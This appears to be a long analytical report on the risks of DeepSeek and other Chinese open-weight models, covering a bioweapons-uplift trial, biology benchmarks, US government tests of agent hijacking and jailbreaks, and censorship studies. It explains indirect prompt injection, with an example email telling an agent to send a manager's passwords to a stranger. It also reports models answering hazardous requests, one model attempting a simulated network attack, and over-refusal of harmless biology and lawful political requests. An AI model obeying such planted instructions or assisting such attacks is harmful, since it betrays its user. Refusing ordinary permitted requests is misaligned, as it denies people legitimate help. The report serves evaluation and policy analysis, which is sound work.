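|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | 0.025 |

Nine people finished the core tasks, four of them with AI. If AI had made no difference, at least four of the nine would have come from the AI group by chance about 76% of the time (p = 0.759). So there is no sign here that AI helped people finish.

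The trial also had little power to detect a difference between the groups. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Since 6.6% of the internet group finished, the true completion rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but the work was far harder than they expected. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

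The partial results look better for AI. Its users succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model pooling all the tasks estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that AI helped at least a little. The researchers chose this pooled analysis after the trial, so it deserves less trust than the main result. They concluded that the benefit was probably modest and unlikely to exceed 2.6-fold per task, which seems about right.

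The chatbots helped only modestly, even though the same models did very well on biology tests. One apparent reason is that assembling DNA required specific sequences and reagents, which the chatbots often got wrong. People who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because much of the difficulty lay in seeing how a thing is done. Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think AI had helped them less, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

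The trial gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so it could not show whether AI helps people get hold of either. Participants did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. The results also apply only to beginners. An experienced biologist would be better at spotting wrong answers and might gain more from correct ones. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that would presumably welcome a reassuring result, although the advance registration and blind assessment left little room to bias the trial towards one.

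Participants could not use R1, because the trial blocked chatbots from every developer except the three American ones. The trial is still the best evidence about R1, because participants had better models. R1 had roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and they could use o1's successor, o3, among others. If those models gave beginners a modest benefit at most, R1 is unlikely to have given them a large one. R1's weak safeguards probably don't undermine this comparison, since the American models ran without their classifiers and the tasks were innocuous enough that the models should rarely have refused to help.

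### A "DeepSeek for bioweapons"

The more serious worry was about later models. Adler, who used to lead dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, made this argument in May 2025, a week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it could not rule out that the model would "significantly help" people with ordinary technical backgrounds to make or obtain bioweapons and use them. Adler considered this the first warning of its kind from a leading developer.

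Adler noted that DeepSeek had roughly matched OpenAI's o1 four months after its preview in September 2024. He thought this had been fairly harmless in itself, because DeepSeek had copied general reasoning. But he saw no secret technique behind Opus 4 either, so he expected other developers to reach its level within months, including some who would take fewer precautions. If one of them released the weights, it could not make any safeguard permanent, and if it was outside the United States, American law would have little power over it. Anyone could then get a model with Opus 4's knowledge of biology and as few safeguards as R1.

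Adler wanted governments to require safety testing by law, perhaps with a minimum testing period before release, and he wanted the US and China to agree on limits instead of racing. He conceded that few people want to kill others with a disease, and that laboratory materials might be harder to get than knowledge. He also conceded that Anthropic might have overestimated its own model, and that it "obviously has some incentive" to call a competitor's model unsafe.

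Adler's argument is weakest where it moves from "cannot rule out" to "can". Anthropic had made a cautious decision under uncertainty, but Adler wrote at times as if the company had proven the ability. Hong and colleagues' trial began a month after his article, and participants could use Opus 4, among other models, from the first day. Access to these models did not give beginners the skills of virologists. This suggests that the first alarm was premature, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong, since the trial could have missed a moderate effect and didn't test planning or acquisition.

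The other steps have held up better. Open models did keep catching up with earlier closed ones, and nobody has found a way to build permanent safeguards into downloadable weights.

### Has the danger arrived?

The developers of the leading closed models now act as though their models can give at least some useful help towards biological weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds, a lower one for help with known types of chemical and biological weapon and a higher one for help with new types. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a test of biological refusals, links Anthropic's lower-threshold safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 to evidence that the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds to pursue known biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model above the lower threshold but below the higher one, because its failings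 still limit how far it can replace scarce human experts.

Once DeepSeek has published a model's weights, it can't respond to this in some of the ways that Anthropic can. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a single model released in two forms. The form for general use has extra safeguards that prevent certain tasks in biology. Anthropic can keep the two forms separate only because it runs the model itself.

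The best open models are some months behind the best American models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. Opus 4, the model that prompted Adler's warning, dates from May 2025, so both open models have probably overtaken it. However, these comparisons measure general ability, and a model that is ahead in programming could still be behind in virology.

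Direct tests of biology support the same conclusion. The most detailed public comparison is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the American company Reflection AI published in November with its open model, Beam. The report compared 13 open models on tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Several were Chinese, including models from DeepSeek and Z.ai, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen.

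| Test | Questions | Expert yardstick | Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 200 | 33% | Kimi K3 59.3%, Qwen 3.8 Max 59.0%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 47.7% |
| Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% | Kimi K3 47.9%, Qwen 3.8 Max 43.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 38.2%, GLM-5.3 37.5% |
| Practical virology | 107 | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 56.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 52.0%, Kimi K3 50.5% |
| Work with dangerous human pathogens | 100 | 31% | GLM-5.2 60.7%, Kimi K3 60.0%, Qwen 3.8 Max 60.0%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 60.0% |

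The expert baseline for the practical virology test is the experts' average score. For the other tests, it is a score that SecureBio says would beat a typical expert. On three of the tests, a model has to pick every correct statement from a list of up to ten and no incorrect ones, so lucky guesses have little effect on the scores. The research problems need written answers, which a panel of three AI models graded. One of the three was a version of GLM-5.2, which was also among the models tested, so those scores are a little less reliable.

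By this measure, open models now have the knowledge whose absence made R1 unlikely to help a bioweapons maker. All 13 models beat the comparison score on dangerous pathogens, and the top score, 61%, went to Beam, an American model. DeepSeek's models did well but did not stand out, so any danger comes from open models in general.

In some of the tests, models had to carry out tasks rather than answer questions. In one, models working as agents had to design pieces of DNA that could later be joined into a longer sequence. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in every attempt on ten targets. In another, which simulated getting a hazardous order past DNA suppliers' screening, Kimi K3 did best, with an average score of 46.2%. These tests are closer to real work than multiple-choice questions, but they still fall well short of laboratory work, because software or an AI jury did the marking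 and nobody ordered or assembled any DNA.

The Chinese models also seldom refused. None of them refused more than 35.9% of *BioTIER*'s high-risk requests in Reflection AI's tests, while SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) recorded a refusal rate of about 99% for Claude Opus 5.5. As a side effect, Claude answered only 37.3% of the harmless biology questions in late October, though this rose to 56.7% a week later. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often and in greater detail than the American ones. CAISI did not check whether the details were right.

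There is little evidence about what people can do with these models. Reflection AI ran a small trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Eight of the ten who used Kimi K3 scored zero, as did nine of the ten who used Beam. The average score was 6.6 for Kimi and 0.4 for Beam, but a single Kimi user, who scored 56, earned about 85% of that group's points.

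Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material uplift. The trial can't support that conclusion, because it had no group working without a model. It could only compare Kimi with Beam, and it was too small even for that. Three people scored above zero, two of them with Kimi, but if the two models were equally helpful, a split at least that favourable to Kimi would happen half the time. The low scores do suggest that most people with no scientific background can't get a usable plan out of Kimi K3 in an afternoon. The person who scored 56 is more worrying than the average, since a biological attack needs only a few capable people, though nobody tested that person's plan in a laboratory.

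Reflection AI also had a reason to compare its model with Kimi rather than a search engine. It judges a release by marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what other open models already provide. That is a reasonable way for a company to decide whether its own release changes anything, but a poor way to find out whether open models are dangerous, because a series of companies could each match the previous one's model and correctly report that they had added no danger.

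Governments have published less about biology than about hacking. Kimi K3 led two of the four knowledge tests, but the joint British and American study of it, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was about cyberattacks. The reported case closest to Amodei's fear involved a closed American model. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. If they had been running R1 on their own machines, DeepSeek could not have seen what they were doing or cut them off.

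## The US government's evaluation

In 2025 the US government tested DeepSeek's models and found that outsiders could hijack them to act against their users far more easily than they could the best American models. The finding is probably right, but the best American models were also more resistant to hijacking than an American open-weight model, by nearly as wide a margin. DeepSeek's models were also much worse at hacking than the best American models, though the gap in science was much smaller. By mid-2026 one Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, resisted every publicly known hijacking attack the government tried, but Chinese models generally remained months behind in capability.

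### Why the government tested DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. NIST has since renamed it CAISSI.

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, track the use of foreign AI and look for security flaws and foreign influence in it. CAISI is also the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. It therefore tested DeepSeek on the White House's instructions and compared it with models from American companies it works with. This is a reason to examine the comparisons closely, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

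CAISI published its results on 30 September 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) described them as the first comprehensive assessment by a government agency of DeepSeek against leading American models. CAISI tested the original R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and three OpenAI models: GPT-5, the cheaper GPT-5-mini, and gpt-oss, the only one of the four American models with open weights. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some public and some private.

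*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran downloaded weights rather than using DeepSeek's hosted service. A company worried about its data would also run the downloaded weights, but this setup excludes DeepSeek's server-side filter, which blocks most jailbreaks. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are not available for download, so CAISI must have used hosted versions, which may have included some of their developers' added protections.

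### Capability and cost

CAISI found that the best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark, but the size of the lead varied a great deal. In a later evaluation, CAISI listed these scores, in per cent, for eight of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
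| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Programming | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU | General knowledge | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
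| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" is fair for hacking, where GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many tasks as V3.1, but it describes the other results poorly. V3.1 beat Opus 4 in science and on both mathematics tests, and it beat gpt-oss on everything except hacking. *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), from FDD, a Washington think tank that wants tighter export controls, reported near parity in science and mathematics. This is a little generous for mathematics, since GPT-5 led by 14 points on one of the two tests.

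R1's scores matter most for the misuse argument. The model, which caused the alarm in January 2025, solved only a sixth of the Cybench tasks and had the lowest score in the table on both hacking tests. R1 rarely refused to help with cyberattacks, as Zhou and colleagues found, but it wasn't very good at them. By the end of the year, however, DeepSeek's V3.1 had more than doubled R1's scores on Cybench and in programming.

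CAISI also challenged DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. Across 13 benchmarks, GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance. DeepSeek's list prices were low, but Ticong explained that the total bill also depends on retries and how often a model calls its tools. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* noted that CAISI acknowledged limits to the comparison, which depends on pairing V3.1 with one American model.

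### What agent hijacking is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools, for example to read email, run code or buy things. Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads to make it act against its user. CAISI gives emails, websites and code repositories as examples of such material. For example, an agent asked to summarise a manager's email has been hijacked if it follows an instruction in one of the messages to send the manager's passwords to a stranger.

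Users jailbreak a model by attacking its safeguards, and any victims are usually other people. When a third party hijacks the model, the victim is the user, who has done nothing wrong and may never find out.

A wrongdoer may retrain an open-weight model to stop it refusing requests, but an honest user has no reason to make an agent easier to hijack. Resistance to hijacking is therefore as useful in a downloaded model as in a hosted one.

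Hijacking is an ordinary security flaw that puts DeepSeek's own customers most at risk. It doesn't fit either of the two arguments about R1 very well, because it involves no misuse by the user and doesn't require the model to serve Beijing's interests.

### Twelve times as likely

CAISI adapted AgentDojo, a public framework for testing agents in simulated environments. It found that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the rates behind this ratio. The last row is the average of the other three.

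| Malicious action attempted | R1-0528 | GPT-5 and Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing login credentials | 37% | 4% | 27% |
| Sending phishing emails | 48% | 3% | 48% |
| Downloading or running malware | 49% | 4% | 28% |
| Average | 44.7% | 3.7% | 34.3% |

R1-0528 attempted the malicious action almost half the time, which makes the 12-fold ratio more serious. The ratio would also be 12 if attackers hijacked one model 12 times in a million attempts and another once in a million, but the difference would hardly matter. Giving an agent built on R1-0528 access to an email account that strangers can write to would be reckless.

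The American models weren't safe either, judging by the base rates. If each attack has a 4% chance of working and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.96²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that ignores a message once will probably ignore it again, but 4% is still a high rate for an agent that reads email all day.

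The ratio also depends on which American models are included. CAISI compared DeepSeek with "frontier" models, which left out gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model. By these figures, gpt-oss was about nine times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as GPT-5 and Opus 4, while R1-0528 was only 1.3 times as likely as gpt-oss. On phishing, R1-0528 and gpt-oss were equal. The gap between gpt-oss and the best American models was therefore about three quarters as large as the gap between DeepSeek and those models. One American open model is too few to show whether openness itself causes the difference.

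CAISI again gives a ratio without a base when it reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025. R1 had only just appeared in January, so the starting point was low. Ticong cites a more useful number from CAISI's evaluation. V3.1 received 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many different models. That was about 25% more than the American open model CAISI used as a baseline.

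DeepSeek was popular, but it hadn't driven American open models out of the market. CAISI reported in December 2025 that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had a tenth of R1's downloads after one month and less than a twentieth of those of the American model gpt-oss. This implies that people downloaded gpt-oss more than twice as often as R1 in the first month.

### The jailbreak result

CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, while the American reference models responded to 8%. Ticong gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models, and mentions phishing and malware among the subjects of the requests.

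CAISI's announcement does not give the number of requests, but a small sample could hardly explain a gap this large. Even with 20 requests per model, a split of 19 to 2 would occur by chance less than once in ten million tests.

The missing filter matters more. In DeepSeek's own test, R1 without the filter gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of jailbroken questions, close to CAISI's 94%. CAISI's figure is therefore believable for a private copy of R1-0528 under this jailbreak, but it probably doesn't apply to DeepSeek's app.

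Openness may explain less of the gap in jailbreaking than in hijacking. CAISI's wording suggests that the American reference models included gpt-oss this time. If so, an open model resisted the jailbreak about as well as closed ones. Hartford disagrees in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calling the larger version of gpt-oss "hilariously easy to jailbreak". Both could be right, since CAISI's figure is for one common technique.

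### Objections to the evaluation

The most detailed criticism of CAISI's work is an essay by Hartford, who makes AI models without the usual refusals. The essay calls the work "a political hit piece disguised as science". One complaint is that CAISI did not test other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, and so presented a general weakness of open models as a Chinese one. This overlooks gpt-oss, an open model that CAISI did test. But the hijacking rates for gpt-oss support Hartford's underlying point, and CAISI tested no open model from outside the United States and China. Its results can show that DeepSeek's models were insecure, but not that this had much to do with their being Chinese.

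Hartford also wanted the comparison to include older American models, to see whether DeepSeek was simply at an earlier stage. That would help explain the weakness but would be no use to anyone choosing a model in September 2025. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) raised the opposite problem, that CAISI hadn't tested V3.2-Exp, which DeepSeek had released that same week.

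Another objection is that outsiders can't reproduce CAISI's private benchmarks. This is a real drawback, but developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes a high score weak evidence of ability. The hijacking test, which produced the most striking result, used a public framework that other researchers can run.

The political framing is harder to defend. Lutnick said the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", although CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices. Hartford concludes that the real purpose was to protect American companies. Lutnick clearly wanted to promote them, but his statement doesn't affect the measurements, and CAISI later published results that fit that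 message less well.

Hartford is right that a model running on a person's own machine sends nothing to China, but wrong to treat this as an answer to the security findings. A hijacked agent with access to email can send out its user's passwords wherever the model runs, and CAISI got its hijacking results from copies it ran itself.

The attacks were also simulated. No real person received a phishing email, and CAISI counted an attempted action even if the agent's tools prevented it from finishing. The rates therefore overstate how often an attack would do damage. On the other hand, CAISI did not tailor the attacks to each model, as a determined criminal would. CAISI had warned about this in an earlier post, which reported that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks well, but that new attacks CAISI developed for it succeeded much more often.

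Better attacks would probably raise the hijacking rates for every model and shrink the ratio between them. Because a rate can't exceed 100%, one model can be 12 times as easy to hijack as another only if attackers hijack the other no more than about 8% of the time. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested attacks through the resources an agent relies on and found that they succeeded 89.6% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 84.1% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

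### Did the gaps narrow?

CAISI later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that summer. It also tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July. NIST's news list has an entry for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August.

CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking to be only a modest improvement on V3.1. It beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved no more Cybench tasks than V3.1.

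To measure V4 Pro's overall capability, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from all the results together. The probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts ability into points. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

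V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. CAISI estimated an eight-month lag because V4 Pro's level was close to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro had performed as well as American models that were only two months old. CAISI found larger gaps on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. One was PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have seen the results and then picked benchmarks that made DeepSeek look bad.

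V4 Pro was, however, cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more, depending on the benchmark.

GLM-5.2 matched the overall performance of an American model released about six months earlier, and in hacking the lag was only about four months. AISI also found that it performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The difference in ability can grow, however, even when the lag shortens. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

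Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but still much worse than the best American models. In the joint test reported by NIST, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. Weak refusals matter more now than they did with R1, which had little hacking ability to misuse.

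The clearest improvement was in resistance to hijacking. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a new private test set in a simulated office with email, calendars and documents. It chose the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model, which is a harder test than using the same attack on all of them. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI didn't report a score for R1-0528 on this test, so the exact size of the improvement is unknown.

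GLM-5.2 also resisted jailbreaks fairly well. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing an attack without an openly malicious purpose. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without added filters and the American models with theirs switched on. That comparison is fair for someone running GLM-5.2 privately, but a company hosting it could add its own filters.

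The evidence for DeepSeek's own progress is mixed. CAISI's evaluation of V4-Pro did not include security results, and GLM-5.2 later appeared more robust than the other Chinese open models CAISI tested, including DeepSeek's V4. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that V4-Pro gave fewer unsafe answers under its set of jailbreaks than it did to plain requests, although jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers across all the models tested from 11.08% to 18.65%. But FAR.AI found that V4-Pro's safeguards failed almost completely under attack. The most likely explanation is that FAR.AI used stronger attacks. If so, DeepSeek has learned to block familiar jailbreaks but not a determined attacker.

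## Censorship and propaganda in the model's answers

R1 censored subjects that the Chinese government restricts. It refused questions about them, left out important facts and repeated official claims. Some of this censorship was in the weights that people downloaded. There is little evidence that R1 promoted Beijing's views to people who had asked about something else, and none of the persuasion experiments described below used it. Anyone with enough computing power could retrain the downloaded model to stop censoring, but users of DeepSeek's app could not retrain the version it ran.

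### What people meant by propaganda

An early New York Times story, which ran in Deccan Herald as *DeepSeek’s answers include Chinese propaganda, researchers say*, warned that R1's answers would "largely reflect the worldview of the Chinese Communist Party". People used "propaganda" to describe several behaviors. A model can refuse to discuss a forbidden subject, or answer but omit the important part. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a Chinese model that answered a question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. A model can also repeat an official claim as fact, such as that Taiwan has always belonged to China, or try to persuade people of the government's views when they haven't raised the subject.

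Someone who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. Omissions and official claims are more likely to mislead people who don't know the subject, and persuasion that users didn't ask for could reach people who would never ask a chatbot about China.

### Asking about Tiananmen

Meyer saw R1's account of Tiananmen Square, where the army crushed protests in June 1989, disappear from DeepSeek's online service. R1 had already written the account, so the server-side filter must have deleted it.

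Developers using the API sometimes got the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) reports this error for four of 646 sensitive topics and an empty reply for eight more.

A downloaded copy has no such filter, but Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found in *R1dacted* that it could still refuse. When they asked R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it replied that it could not answer because it was an AI assistant "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". That refusal must have come from training. R1 also refused without its usual reasoning, which suggests it had learned a stock reply.

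The training didn't always work. R1 sometimes wrote about the massacre, as Meyer's vanishing text shows, and Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked it to summarise or translate articles on sensitive subjects. The six distilled models censored only between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 questions that the full R1 had censored.

This probably explains why early reports about local copies conflicted. Meyer's copy, which discussed Tiananmen freely, was almost certainly a distilled model, while the user whose copy recited official lines may have had the full R1.

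### What Chinese law requires

China issued its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in the summer of 2023. As Pan and Xu explain, Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Article 17 requires a company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing cybersecurity and data laws.

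The rules also require companies to prevent illegal content by screening it and retraining their models, which helps explain why DeepSeek did not rely on a filter alone. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, audits how models respond to politically sensitive questions. By November 2025, 611 AI services had registered, according to CEIAS, a European think tank.

Pan and Xu found some evidence that the rules changed how models behave. ChatGLM, a Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused 10% of political questions in Chinese, while three later Chinese models refused between 32% and 60%. This evidence is weak because it includes only one early model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower refusal rate.

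The law doesn't seem to have required DeepSeek to put so much censorship into R1's weights. When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B locally, it clearly refused only 13 of their 10,030 questions, but it was much stricter on Alibaba's website. Alibaba apparently applied most of the censorship on its servers.

### How much did R1 censor?

Naseh and colleagues drew up a list of 96 sensitive subjects from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They collected questions about these subjects from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and discarded any that one of three other models treated as harmful. They did this because an existing set of questions about the Chinese Communist Party contained many dangerous requests, and OpenAI's o3-mini refused about 83% of it. From the remaining questions, they kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 refused 2.7% of these outright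 and gave a stock answer favourable to China to the rest.

The researchers selected these questions because they were censored, so they can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors. To estimate that rate, Naseh and colleagues generated 30 new questions on each of the 96 subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 subjects and more than 90% of the questions on 86. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign.

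R1 seems to have been more heavily censored than V3. V3 censored 13.4% of the 10,030 questions, but that comparison favours V3 because the researchers picked the questions using R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a separate ten-question test about Taiwan, in which R1 scored zero in both Chinese and English while DeepSeek's ordinary chat model scored five in Chinese. The paper suggests that advanced reasoning comes with more thorough censorship. Naseh and colleagues' results make this unlikely, since R1's censored answers usually contained no reasoning. DeepSeek may simply have given R1 more political training.

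Qiu and colleagues found far less censorship. They asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's programming interface, to comment on 646 topics from the same archive. R1 gave no answer on 12 of them (1.9%). On another 72 (11.1%), it used words from the topic in its reasoning but none of them in its answer. Neither happened with 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics.

Distilled models can't explain why Naseh and colleagues' earlier study found more censorship, though Qiu and colleagues suggested they did. The earlier study's main results came from the full R1, and the distilled models censored almost nothing. The wording of the requests probably matters more, because "please comment on this social issue" is a gentler prompt than a pointed question. The two studies also defined censorship differently. Naseh and colleagues would count an answer that recites the official position on Taiwan as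 censorship, but Qiu and colleagues' measure would not count it if it contained the word "Taiwan".

Qiu and colleagues looked for subtler changes by giving R1's reasoning to V3 and comparing V3's answers with R1's. R1's answers more often left out words such as "transparency" and "fact". They also more often used "innovation" and "enhance", words that Qiu and colleagues link to the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The omissions are suggestive, but the added words are too ordinary to be good evidence of propaganda. The comparison is also limited because V3 is a DeepSeek model too.

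### Comparisons with Western models

In its September 2025 evaluation, the US government's CAISI asked models politically sensitive questions and checked the answers for inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these claims as the American models. The absolute rates were fairly low. Ticong reported that V3.1 agreed with the misleading claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. If the four-to-one ratio held for V3.1 in each language, the American rates would have been about 1% and 3%.

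CAISI later repeated the test with more questions. In December it reported that R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and was the most censored Chinese model it had tested. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about as many in Chinese but only 7% in English, so an English speaker trying it would have seen little of its slant. The two rounds used different questions, so the rise from V3.1's 12% to R1-0528's 26% isn't evidence that R1-0528 was worse.

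Pan and Xu's study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time, while the American models refused at most 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models.

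One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu acknowledge that such errors can come from gaps in a model's knowledge as well as from censorship. But the difference between Chinese and American models was smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, so general quality can't explain all of it. Chinese-language training data can't fully explain it either, because the difference between the countries' models was much larger than the difference between answers in Chinese and English.

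In the most informative experiment, Liu, Yu and colleagues (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, 2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities in different countries, changing only the cities and the name of the government. The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
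| Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek's | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small open models (one Llama, one Qwen) | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain this pattern, because the requests were otherwise identical. The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often (59.7%) than requests to express an opinion (32.6%). They refused even pro-government requests to organise people 53.7% of the time. Earlier research had found the same priority on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated some criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

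In Chinese, the models often avoided helping without refusing, for instance by directing users to official channels. Such answers made up 23% of responses in Chinese and 2% in English. A test that counts only refusals would therefore understate how censored the models are in Chinese.

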